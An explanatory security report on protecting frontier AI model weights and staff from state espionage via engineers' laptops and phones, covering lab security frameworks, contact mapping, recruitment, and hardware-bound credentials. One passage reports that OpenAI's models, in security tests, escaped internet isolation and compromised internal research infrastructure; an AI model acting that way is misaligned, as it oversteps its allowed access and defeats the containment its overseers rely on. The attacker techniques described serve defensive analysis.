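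These protections cover a narrower set of attackers than a travelling engineer may face. Anthropic excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. If a state targeted such an engineer and took over her laptop, the attack would be outside the standard's scope because of who the attacker was, and probably also because of whose access he was using. The measures might still stop him, but Anthropic doesn't claim they would.

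Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind this standard. The original policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards, including against the theft of weights, if a model became capable enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, is organised around a public roadmap and reports on risk. The roadmap names "preventing theft, sabotage and/or manipulation of our AI models" as a priority, which is a goal rather than a description of a working control. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice.

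OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, lists similar measures for unreleased models. These measures include encryption, approval by several people, detailed records and a limit on how fast authorised staff can use the interface to the weights. OpenAI also runs its models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. The framework does not give the speed limits or the number of people with access.

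A list of controls is weak evidence that the controls work. During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's own models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two months earlier, the company's framework had listed restricted outgoing connections as one of its controls. An AI model in a test is a different attacker from a spy with an engineer's laptop, but both can exploit gaps in the separation between internal systems.

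OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the repairs. The company added barriers between its research systems and the internet, so that compromising one program should not be enough to get through. It also reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time) and began improving how it collects and checks security records. OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its models, but reducing standing privileges would also give an intruder on an engineer's laptop less access. As of August, OpenAI had only started to implement some of the requirements.

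Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases the security required for a model's weights on what the model can do. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, models that pose serious misuse risks now need "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that an earlier version required Security Level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team doing AI research.

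However, Google may accept a lower security level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because other developers protect similar models to the same level. If every developer used that test, they could all stay at the same inadequate level.

Outside checks cover only part of this. Anthropic and OpenAI both have SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certification, two common forms of security audit. The auditors check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, but they don't imitate a state trying to steal a model. Both companies also use penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, but neither document gives the results. Anthropic reports that outside auditors suggested important improvements to its early design, but doesn't say what they were.

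According to Anthropic's record of policy changes, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers. How much these reviews reveal about the security of the weights will depend on what the reviewers can see. Google tests its own infrastructure, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that the framework relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

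None of the three developers has publicly shown that it could stop a state from using a privileged engineer's laptop to reach its weights. In 2024, RAND considered WSL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Some of its experts thought WSL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Doesn't research need broad access to the weights?

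Researchers can reasonably object that tight controls would stop them from doing their jobs. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work, give the user full access to the weights. None of RAND's restricted interfaces would allow those tools to run as they do now.

OpenAI's experience supports the objection. Its older post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls exceptions to the normal rules vital in some cases, as long as other safeguards compensate. After the July incident, OpenAI found that stronger security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many projects were still on hold in mid-August while staff moved them to safer systems. A developer in a close race will be tempted to allow more exceptions.

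Some experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, and others thought this unrealistic. The best reply to that objection is that most people don't need a copy of the model. They can test it, use it to write code and train it further through an interface that never exposes the weights. Better interfaces would make the limit less disruptive, which would narrow the disagreement.

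Research into how a model works is harder to fit into this arrangement, but RAND suggests giving each approved researcher an environment where she can run any code she likes and take out 1 gigabyte of results a month. An intruder who took over her account would need more than 87 years to copy out the 1.05-terabyte model using the full allowance, or almost nine years to copy out a tenth of it. Because the allowances add up, RAND would also cap the number of accounts, for example at 50, which together could be used to copy out the whole model in 21 months.

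A monthly allowance of one gigabyte is plenty for charts and summaries but not for raw data. If a researcher wanted to record the activity inside one part of a model as it processes text, and each piece of a word produced 32 kilobytes of data, she would use up her allowance after about 23,000 words. She would have to do the analysis where the weights are kept and take away only the conclusions. This is possible, but it means rewriting software designed to have everything in one place.

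A few people will still need full access, and RAND proposes that they work in an isolated room. Such a room is expensive and hard to provide for many researchers, but a laptop in a hotel cannot reach the weights used inside it.

On balance the reply is convincing for most staff, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that securing weights will interfere less with daily work than securing algorithmic insights. It is less convincing for the engineers who build and repair the restricted systems, because some of them must be able to change the interface, raise the limit or move the weights to a new data centre. A state would most want to find those engineers. Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its own controls and the ways around them.

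## What does a phone add, and what is a map of contacts worth?

To identify the few engineers who can change the controls on a model's weights, a state may find a colleague's phone more useful than her laptop. The phone holds less code, but it can show whom she talks to, what they complain about and where they are going next.

### How does a phone differ from a laptop?

The table describes common practice, and individual engineers vary a good deal.

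| | Laptop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Code and research documents | Often many local copies | Mostly attachments and photos of screens or whiteboards |
| Conversation | Work chat and email | The same, plus private messages and calls |
| Location | Patchy | Often a detailed record going back months or years |
| Personal accounts | Some | Most, including banking, health and travel |
| Part in signing in | Holds session tokens and keys | Holds tokens for its own apps and often approves sign-ins on other devices |
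| Microphone | Mostly where she works | In almost every room she enters |
| Employer's control | Usually owns and manages it | Often has little, because the phone is hers |

Many services send a code or an approval request to the user's phone as the second factor. An intruder who has an engineer's password and controls her phone may therefore be able to supply both factors. A physical security key avoids this weakness because the login doesn't rely on a code or approval from the phone.

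Location history can reveal things an employer doesn't know. ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology while working with Chinese* reports that US prosecutors alleged a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. Anyone tracking his phone would have known where he was.

The microphone matters because much know-how is brief enough to say aloud. Recordings are also easy to move. At 24 kilobits per second, enough for clear speech, an hour of audio is about 11 megabytes. A month of meetings, say 160 hours, is 1.7 gigabytes, about one six-hundredth the size of the 1.05-terabyte model in the earlier example. A phone can send that over the mobile network, where the developer's egress limits don't apply.

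A phone in a bag records badly, though, and constant recording drains the battery. A company can also ask people to leave their phones outside a sensitive meeting, which takes almost no effort but does not protect the conversation over dinner afterwards.

### Why doesn't end-to-end encryption protect the messages?

Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which means the sender's phone scrambles each message and only the devices in the conversation can unscramble it. The app's servers pass messages on without being able to read them. This is good protection against a government that controls the telephone network in the country an engineer is visiting.

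But the recipient's phone has to display the message in readable form, so someone who controls the phone can read it, along with any stored history, without breaking the encryption. Disappearing messages reduce the history an intruder finds at first, but they do little against one who keeps access, because he can read new messages before they are deleted.

One compromised phone also exposes what everybody else wrote in a group chat, however careful they were with their own phones. Suppose 30 researchers share a chat and each phone has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised (an invented figure). If the chances are independent, there is a 26 per cent chance that somebody outside the group can read the chat.

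In June 2026, The Hacker News reported that a group called SiribClone had tricked Russian military personnel into installing fake photo-sharing apps, sometimes by posing as women seeking a relationship. The group's Android spyware could collect photos, videos, documents and location data. The group also used a tool that stored stolen Telegram sessions and let its operators review the captured messages. An intelligence service would want similar data from anyone's phone, including an engineer's.

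### What can a service learn from a contact map?

A contact map records who communicates with whom, how often and about what, using data from a person's accounts and devices. Part of it is metadata, which is information about a message or call other than its content, such as the time and the people involved.

Metadata alone can reveal sensitive information about a person. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell (2016), in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, collected records, but not the content, of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages from 823 volunteers. They could infer that one volunteer had a heart-rhythm disorder from the numbers that person had been in touch with, which included a cardiology practice and a hotline for a heart monitor.

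An earlier study is closer to what a recruiter would want to know. In *Inferring friendship network structure by using mobile phone data* (2009), Eagle, Pentland and Lazer followed 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for nine months, using phones that logged calls and nearby devices. The logs let them identify 95 per cent of the friendships that participants reported in surveys, and helped predict who was satisfied at work.

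These results don't transfer directly to a stolen phone. Eagle and colleagues had logging software on every participant's phone, whereas a spy with one phone sees mostly its owner's side of each relationship. The heart case shows that such an inference is possible, but not how often it would be right. But the spy can usually read the messages too, so he has less need to guess.

The next table gives examples of what a service might look for and how it could go wrong.

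| What the service wants to know | What a phone might show | How the service could be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Who works on what | Project chats and regular meetings | People stay in old chats after changing projects |
| Who is influential | Whom others ask before making a decision | An assistant may handle the most messages |
| Who is unhappy | Complaints, or messages to recruiters | Plenty of people complain and stay for years |
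| Who is short of money | Requests for loans, talk of debts | A joke, or a problem already solved |
| Who is about to travel | Bookings and shared calendars | Plans change |
| Whom a message could plausibly come from | Who writes to whom, when and in what tone | The recipient may check by phone |

The last row links the contact map to the break-ins described earlier. An engineer who would probably ignore a file from a stranger may well open one that seems to come from a colleague, arrives when he normally writes and mentions the experiment they discussed on Tuesday. The LastPass intruder used stolen information to choose his next target, and a contact map would help an intruder both choose a target and approach them.

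One phone reveals only part of a company's staff. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees and each phone reveals 150 of them, or 5 per cent. If the contacts were random, ten phones would reveal about 40 per cent of the staff rather than 50, because some people would appear on more than one phone. Ten phones from one team would reveal far fewer people, because colleagues tend to know the same people. A single phone belonging to a recruiter or an executive's assistant could be worth more than all ten.

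A state can learn researchers' employers, job titles and past collaborators without touching a phone, because researchers put their names on papers, list their jobs on LinkedIn and speak at conferences. This should lower any estimate of what a map of contacts adds. Public sources reveal much less about who works on an unannounced project or who has stopped speaking to his manager. A state that knows 2,000 names but has time to approach only 20 people needs that information to choose them.

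### Have spies gone after AI staff?

The public evidence on phones is disputed. In June 2025 iVerify, which sells phone security software, published *iVerify Uncovers Evidence of Zero-Click Mobile Exploitation in the U.S.* The company examined crash records from about 50,000 iPhones and found a very rare kind of crash on phones belonging to people at political campaigns, news organisations, governments and AI companies. It believed someone had targeted six phones and saw signs of a successful break-in on two.

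Apple rejected this. It attributed the crashes to an ordinary software bug, which it had already fixed. It said it knew of no credible sign that anyone had exploited the bug. iVerify claimed only moderate confidence and had not recovered any spyware.

The pattern that iVerify found suspicious, a rare crash on the phones of prominent people, is also weaker evidence than it seems. People who expect to be targeted are more likely to install iVerify's software, so they are probably overrepresented in its sample. There were only six suspected cases, spread over four kinds of organisation, so very few can have involved AI staff. The findings justify further investigation, but they don't establish that a state broke into an AI researcher's phone.

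There is better evidence that states approach people through job offers, although most of it concerns other professions. In 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that China was aggressively using job platforms to target people for information. The Hacker News reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations fabricated.

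The US Justice Department then seized 13 internet domains belonging to sham consulting companies. The companies had advertised vague analyst and consulting jobs on sites such as Upwork and Wellfound to recruit current or former government and military staff. Recruiters pressed candidates for confidential information and reports from "insider" sources, and paid in cryptocurrency.

The same method would work on an AI engineer, for whom requests for paid consulting are ordinary. With a contact map, the recruiter could skip the public advertisement and write only to the people most likely to accept.

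North Korea instead tries to get its own people hired. The Hacker News reports that CrowdStrike attributed 47 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies between April 2025 and March 2026 to one North Korean group known for this tactic. The figure covers only attacks in which a person, rather than malware alone, operated inside the victim's systems. It also includes the group's other campaigns, so it isn't a count of fake employees.

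According to the indictment described by ABC News, Ding also received a job offer, to become chief technology officer of an early-stage Chinese technology company. The offer came within weeks after his first uploads from Google, so it may not have caused the copying. It is also not a proven case of state recruitment, because the judge later found no evidence at trial tying his colleagues in China to the government.

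A firmer case is that of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee whom a US jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform (The Straits Times, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*). An employee with access could look up accounts for the officials, so they didn't need to break into Twitter.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. The model sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

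Prosecutors charged the engineer arrested over it, a Saudi national, with using a device to intercept conversations, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors do not allege that anyone broke into a laptop or phone, so the case is not evidence of how often that happens. It is useful here because the court filings describe in unusual detail what someone might want to know about a developer's people and meetings.

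Much of it concerned who would be where. The complaint alleges that the engineer used a company productivity tool to ask about building addresses and about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, according to Mint's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. AsiaOne, citing another filing, reports that he also tried to find out which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

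Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which credits the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Prosecutors allege that the engineer repeatedly asked it about meetings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry. After ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly asked for any internal context on the meeting, such as Slack messages.

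Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned before the arrest that internal AI tools with broad access might reveal restricted information to people who are not authorised to see it. Such a tool can also build much of a contact map, since it can search calendars, documents and chats together and summarise who met whom. An intruder would otherwise have to piece that together from one person's messages.

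A prosecutor told the court that by late November investigators had found 540 recordings on one of the engineer's devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Antena 3 reports that the recordings total more than 160 hours and that at least one is of a meeting with a foreign government. According to the complaint, the recorder was installed about two days before it was discovered, which is too short a time to record 160 hours. If the prosecutors' figures are right, most of the recordings must therefore come from earlier or from another device.

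The purpose of the recordings is unsettled. In October, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help his own business, a foreign government or both, The Straits Times reports. In November they told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later a prosecutor said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The two statements are compatible, because an employee can have company secrets on a computer without having stolen them.

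His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." At the time, his trial was due to begin on 20 January 2027, although the defence planned to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegations are true, someone who already worked inside the company still went to a lot of trouble to listen to its executives. Meetings contain information that a repository doesn't, such as what the company plans to build next, which partners it trusts and what it will accept in a negotiation. An attendee's compromised phone could have picked up the same conversation, without a separate recorder for security staff to find.

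The engineer's WhatsApp messages with the Saudi royal who tried to hire him show why private conversations are valuable to a recruiter. He agreed to go but said he wouldn't leave until he fully owned the shares OpenAI had granted him, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*. Trying to hire someone is not a crime, but any rival service that could read these messages would have learned who wanted him, that he was willing to go and roughly what was holding him back.

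### Do contacts outlast everything else on the device?

Participants in RAND's workshop consistently described human intelligence, meaning getting information from and through people, as the highest-priority threat to algorithmic insights. They rated it as highly feasible for attackers of every class, from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven routes: bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a job candidate, pressuring the organisation, using former employees, and drawing out secrets in conversation.

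This ranking needs careful reading because it came largely from discussion among 20 people and concerns insights, not weights. Some technical routes, such as using exposed credentials, were also rated feasible for every class of attacker. Much of what worried the participants was accidental disclosure, such as an employee saying too much at a party or in a conference talk, which a listener can benefit from without a map of the employee's contacts.

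The ranking shows why a state might keep using an engineer's contacts long after the stolen credentials have stopped working, since a company can cancel a session token in minutes but can't change who the engineer knows. It doesn't show that contacts are the most valuable thing on a phone.

Some information in a contact map goes out of date faster than the rest. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that half of the travel information goes out of date every month, half of the information about grievances and debts does so every six months, and a fifth of the working relationships change each year.

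| Part of the yield | Still useful after a month | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, all cancelled on day 7 | None | None | None |
| Travel plans | 50% | Almost none | None |
| Grievances and debts | 89% | 25% | 2% |
| Working relationships | 98% | 80% | 51% |

The details in a map of contacts that would help most with an approach next week go out of date first. Knowledge of who trusts whom lasts longer, and even a job change may not make it useless. If a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, she would still open messages from her old colleagues, and the map now includes someone at a second company.

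Relationships probably outlast most of what a state takes from a device, although this is a judgement that no public data can test. Stolen know-how, like a contact, can't be cancelled, but even the most durable method eventually loses its value, and a good contact can supply the methods that replace it.

A developer that discovers the theft can still make the map less useful by telling the people on it to expect approaches and to confirm unusual requests in person or by phone. A forged message works less well on someone who has been told to expect one, and a worried employee may report a recruiter she would otherwise have answered. The company may need to warn people who never travelled and who work somewhere else. If the phone belonged to the engineer, the company may not know whom to warn until she lets someone examine it.

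## How much do hardware-bound credentials cut the yield?

A thief who copies a session token or key from an engineer's laptop can use it on his own machine, where her employer's security software can't detect him. Hardware-bound credentials make that copy useless or nearly useless.

Browser makers first tried to stop malware from copying session tokens. According to Okta, Google added a new layer of encryption to Chrome's stored data in 2024, and the developers of credential-stealing malware quickly worked around it. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that software alone can't reliably prevent the theft on any operating system, because malware on a machine can read the files and memory where a browser keeps its cookies (the small files that hold most session tokens). In its newer approach, Google assumes that thieves will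 copy tokens and gives them very little time to use the copies.

### How does binding work?

The method depends on a chip that can sign data with a private key but does not release the key. Most Windows laptops have one called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and recent Macs have the Secure Enclave. Weeden and Ho, in a 2025 white paper for the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, describe how it protects a browser session:

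1. After the engineer signs in, her laptop creates a key pair and keeps the private half in the chip.
2. The browser sends the public half to the service, which stores it with the record of her session.
3. The service issues a session token that lasts only a few minutes.
4. When the token runs out, the service sends a new challenge, which is a piece of data for the laptop to sign. The chip signs it, the service checks the signature against the stored public half, and the browser receives a fresh token.

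A thief can use a copied token until it expires, but he can't renew it. An old signature won't help him either, because each challenge is different.

Suppose the token lasts five minutes, and the company would have taken seven days to cancel an ordinary one. Binding cuts the thief's time from 10,080 minutes to five at most, a fall of 99.95 per cent. The amount stolen may not fall by as much. At 100 megabits per second, a thief can copy 3.75 gigabytes in five minutes, which could include a lot of source code. But he would have to start at once, with the download already automated, because the token would expire long before the 48 hours that the attacker in the earlier example waited. A transfer that fast might also set off an alarm.

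### Where can a company use it?

**Signing in.** A passkey is a key pair that replaces a password. The engineer confirms each sign-in with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and her device then signs the service's challenge. A physical security key does the same job but is a separate device that she plugs in or taps. Not all passkeys are hardware-bound. Some stay on one device, while others sync between a person's devices (Delitz, 2025, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained*), and a synced passkey is only as safe as the account that syncs it.

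A passkey protects the sign-in but not the session token issued afterwards. Weeden and Ho expect attackers who can no longer beat the login to steal these tokens instead. CircleCI's intruder copied a session, and a passkey would not have made that session less useful.

Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) is a proposed web standard that applies the four steps above to browser sessions. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the first public draft, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, in 2025. The chip signs each renewal without requiring a touch, because a five-minute token may need 12 renewals an hour at every service the engineer has open, which is too many to approve by hand.

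**Application tokens.** Phone apps, command-line programs and coding agents often use OAuth tokens rather than browser cookies. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the program signs every request and renewal with a private key, so a token stolen without that key is useless immediately. But DPoP does not guarantee that the key is in a chip. Weeden and Ho call it best practice to make the key impossible to extract. If a program left the key in an ordinary file beside the token, DPoP would add little protection, because malware could copy both.

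Mutual TLS gets a similar result through the encrypted connection. Normally only the server proves its identity with a certificate, but under mutual TLS the program must do so too, and the service ties the token to the program's certificate. This can work well between machines that a company manages, but Weeden and Ho consider it a poor fit for phone apps. They note that some open banking rules already require tokens bound to the program that requested them.

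An engineer can keep the private half of an SSH key on a physical security key or in her laptop's security chip, so a copy of her disk doesn't include it. OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, has supported security keys since 2020 and by default requires the user to touch the device each time it signs.

Short-lived certificates address a different weakness, the difficulty of removing an old public key from hundreds of servers. The company's certificate service signs a statement that the engineer's key may log in until, say, 6 p.m. The servers trust that service, so nobody has to add her key to each server or remember to remove it. A company needs both short-lived certificates and hardware-bound keys. A thief who copies a private key stored as an ordinary file can still use it until the certificate expires. He can't copy a key held in hardware, but if it has no expiry date and he steals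 the device, he may be able to use the device itself.

| Credential | When the key signs | What a copy is worth on another machine | Touch or fingerprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key or device-bound passkey | At each sign-in | Nothing, because the copy lacks the private key | Usually |
| Browser session with DBSC | At each renewal | A few minutes of access | No |
| Application token with DPoP | At each request | Nothing, if the private key is in hardware | No |
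| Application token with mutual TLS | At each new connection | Nothing, if the private key is in hardware | No |
| SSH key in hardware | At each new connection | Nothing | Depends on the device and settings |

### How widely deployed is it in late 2026?

Passkeys are the most established, and Weeden and Ho report that all the major browsers support them. Bound browser sessions are much newer, and whether an engineer has one depends on her browser, her operating system and the website.

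Rubery's *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* announced support in Chrome 145, and Ackerman and colleagues describe the public launch in Chrome 146 in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) lists the feature in Edge 147 but doesn't name the operating systems. The table also draws on a survey last checked on 3 October 2026 by Delitz, who writes for a company that sells login software.

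| Browser | Windows | macOS | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Gradual rollout since version 147 | No |
| Edge | Probably | Probably | No |
| Safari | Not available | None announced | None announced |
| Firefox | No | No | No |

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes the standard, according to Delitz. Thomson (2025) also criticized the design in *Device-Bound Session Credentials Analysis*, proposing that W3C's technical reviewers record themselves as "unsatisfied" and recommending an approach closer to how cookies already work.

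The slow arrival on Macs matters because many programmers use them, as the Nx attack showed. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that his Mac was in a control group. Google had switched off key creation in Chrome for this group so that it could compare these users with everyone else.

Among the big sign-in providers, Google has gone furthest. In *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), Google announced in May that binding was on by default for Workspace and personal accounts in Chrome on Windows, and that administrators could not turn it off. Android Authority's *The Chrome browser is getting a big safety upgrade* reports a 60-day rollout from 25 May, so it should have finished by late July. Delitz reports that Workspace's requirements for binding still specified Windows in October. An engineer's Google work account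 may therefore not use binding on a Mac, even if the browser supports it.

Okta took part in Google's trials, but its study of stolen AI accounts describes these as "early days" for DBSC because each website has to add support. Microsoft helped design the standard, but its tools for website developers are at an earlier stage than its browser. *Experimental support for Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in ASP.NET Core* (Lock, 2026) describes a package still marked experimental in September. Neither Okta's study nor Microsoft's browser notes state that the company's own sign-in service binds every browser session.

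The best public figure on coverage comes from Report URI, a small web-security service that began offering device-bound sessions at every login on 1 September 2026. Three weeks later, 67.7 per cent of its active sessions were bound (Helme, 2026, *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login*). Its customers are mostly security specialists and developers, so their browsers may resemble those of an AI developer's staff more than the general public's. Even in this group, nearly a third of sessions were unbound.

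That figure measures coverage, not how much theft the binding prevented. Ackerman and colleagues write that Google saw "a significant reduction in session theft" among protected sessions, but they give no number and don't explain how Google measured the reduction. A fall among protected sessions could also overstate the benefit if thieves moved on to unprotected ones. Google's control groups should allow a proper comparison, and publishing one would help companies decide how much to spend on binding.

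### What does binding do at each depth of compromise?

The benefit depends heavily on whether the attacker copies the disk, uses the credentials on another machine or stays on the laptop.

| Compromise | With ordinary credentials | With every credential bound |
|---|---|---|
| One-time copy of the disk | Documents, code and any working keys | The same documents and code, but no usable keys |
| Use from another machine | Access until expiry or cancellation | A few minutes at most |
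| Lasting presence on the laptop | Whatever the engineer can reach | Much the same, but only through her laptop |

Binding credentials to hardware does not protect files already on the disk, so a border officer who copies a readable drive still gets any code on it.

Against use from another machine, binding is very effective, provided that it covers every route to the same system. Suppose an engineer can open the code store with a browser session, an SSH key or a coding agent's token. Suppose also that each unbound copy has a 50 per cent chance of still working when the thief tries it, and that these chances are independent (both assumptions are invented). His chance of getting in is:

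chance = 1 − 0.5 ^ (number of unbound credentials)

| Credentials still unbound | Thief's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| Three | 87.5% |
| Two | 75% |
| One | 50% |
| None | Close to zero after a few minutes |

Binding only the browser session lowers the attacker's chance by 12.5 percentage points, while binding the last of the three credentials lowers it by 50. A company that binds only two of them therefore does most of the work but gets less than half of the benefit.

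Binding doesn't keep out an attacker who is still on the laptop, as W3C's DBSC draft states explicitly. Any program running as the user can probably ask the chip to sign, so the attacker doesn't need to extract the private key.

Hardware-bound credentials still help somewhat. W3C argues that malware is easier to detect when it has to act on the victim's own machine. The intruder also loses access whenever the laptop is off, so if it is on for 10 hours a day, the intruder has 70 hours of access a week rather than 168. Once the security team isolates the laptop, the intruder can no longer use its bound credentials, whereas an ordinary token would keep working on the intruder's own computer.

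In the CircleCI case, a hardware-bound session would have forced the intruder to work through the engineer's laptop for the six days before he took the data. That would have been harder, but the company's antivirus software had already missed his malware, so he might well have succeeded anyway.

Binding credentials to employees' laptops would probably have helped little in the Vercel breach, because the intruder is thought to have stolen the crucial token from Context.ai, which held it on an employee's behalf. The token would have been harder to use elsewhere only if it had been bound to a key in Context.ai's own hardware.

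A capable state may respond to binding by staying on more devices. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without binding, attackers would copy the credentials and leave on 60 of 100 compromised laptops, and stay on the other 40. Full binding would protect the company's servers in 60 cases if no attacker changed his approach, but in only 40 if 20 of those who would have left stayed because copying no longer worked. Those 20 would have to install something that survives on the laptop and remains hidden, which is much harder than copying a disk in a hotel room. For an OC4 operation, this adds work and risk but is probably not a decisive obstacle.

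### What does a required touch add?

Malware on the laptop can't perform the touch that a physical security key requires. W3C's draft deliberately separates passkeys, which require the user's consent, from DBSC keys, which work silently in the background. A company can use silent binding for ordinary work and require a touch for actions that could do serious damage, such as exporting a whole repository, creating a new key or asking for access to model weights.

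How much requiring a touch helps depends on what each touch permits. If one touch opens a 60-second window, as in RAND's example for access to weights, and the engineer touches her key 20 times a day, the windows total 20 minutes, or about 3 per cent of a 10-hour day. An intruder who has prepared his requests could still do a lot in that time. If each touch permits only one action, he needs a separate touch for each request.

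An attacker may get the engineer to approve some of his requests. A security key with no screen can't show her what she is approving, and somebody who touches it 20 times a day may not question another request. Confirmation on a separate device that describes the action ("export 400 repositories") is safer, as long as she reads it. An unexpected request can also reveal the attack if staff know to report it.

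Requiring a touch on a security key can't protect ordinary reading, because no researcher would accept a touch for every document or chat message she opens. An intruder who only wants to read what she reads will rarely encounter this requirement.

### Which gaps are left to policy?

The most common gap is a service that doesn't support binding. A company may be able to solve this once for its internal tools, since Weeden and Ho explain that DBSC can run on a gateway in front of existing applications with few changes to them. For outside services such as chat or code hosting, the company has to either wait for the supplier to add binding or make it a condition of the contract.

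Even a service that supports binding may not require it. Google's guide for web developers, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, explains that Chrome sometimes falls back to an ordinary long-lived cookie if the site still keeps one. The fallback prevents people from losing access, but it also leaves a credential worth stealing. Binding can also fail while everything appears to work. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones in this way.

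Weeden and Ho advise companies to choose systems that can refuse unbound sessions for sensitive applications. Refusing them would shut out Firefox, Safari and phones for now, which is acceptable for a code store that engineers open from company laptops, but probably not for email. Google gives Workspace administrators a log of binding events, so they can at least check which sessions are bound.

Single sign-on is harder to protect because binding an engineer's session with the sign-on service does not automatically bind the separate sessions she then opens at the code store and elsewhere. W3C's draft warns that if malware is already on the laptop when one of those sessions begins, the attacker may be able to tie the session to a key he controls. The proposed fix is for the new session to use the key from the original sign-on, which may predate the compromise. Ackerman and colleagues listed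 this as future work in April 2026. In August, Cáceres (2026), commenting for W3C's technical reviewers, was still advising the working group on which other group to coordinate with.

DBSC also gives a website no guarantee about which device it is dealing with or what state that device is in. Its designers chose this to protect users' privacy, a sensible choice for the public web. Employers usually want to know more, and Weeden and Ho mention a proposed extension for companies that would let a service verify where the key is held.

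A company that issues hardware-bound credentials also needs to set a deadline for cancelling older keys. Many cloud keys, repository tokens and API keys are plain strings with no private key behind them, and issuing bound credentials doesn't cancel the ones engineers already have. GitGuardian's retest of leaked secrets suggests that companies can't rely on these to expire on their own. Okta recommends moving programs from API keys to short-lived OAuth tokens bound with DPoP. A company that does this still has to find and cancel the old keys, including any that engineers have pasted into coding agents' settings.

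Account recovery can undo the protection of hardware-bound credentials. If a help desk will enrol a new device after a phone call from an engineer who has lost her laptop abroad, an attacker can try calling and posing as her. A state with a map of her contacts would know her manager's name, her travel dates and how she writes. The company can give each traveller a second security key to carry separately and require it for any new enrolment. If she loses that key too, a colleague who knows her can confirm her identity on a video call that the company starts, and the new device can have access to email but not to code until she is home.

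The same rule should apply to an engineer who is already signed in. If she can add a new device without a fresh touch, an intruder who controls her session for five minutes can too, and the device he adds will have its own valid hardware-bound key.

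## How much do device checks and reduced access for travel cut the yield?

Hardware-bound credentials do little against an intruder who stays on an engineer's laptop, but the employer can check the laptop's security state whenever it connects, which may reveal the intruder. The employer can also reduce the laptop's access during a trip, which limits what the intruder can get if the check misses him.

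### How does a device check affect access?

Many companies used to trust any machine on the office network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, instead describes a design in which a company puts a checkpoint in front of each system. An engineer has to pass the same checkpoint whether she is at her desk or in a hotel.

When the engineer opens a code repository, her request goes to a gateway, which passes it to a central program called the policy engine. The program checks the request, her identity and permissions, the state of her laptop, the repository's requirements and reports of current attacks. The repository might require a second factor or ban connections from foreign networks. The gateway then opens the connection, refuses it or allows less than she asked for, such as reading files but not changing them.

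The device posture check covers the laptop, testing things like whether the company manages it, whether its disk is encrypted and whether it has the latest updates. Rose and colleagues describe two ways to combine the result with the other factors in an access decision. A company can require every condition to be met, so one late update may lock the engineer out, or it can add the results into a score, so a good result elsewhere may make up for the late update.

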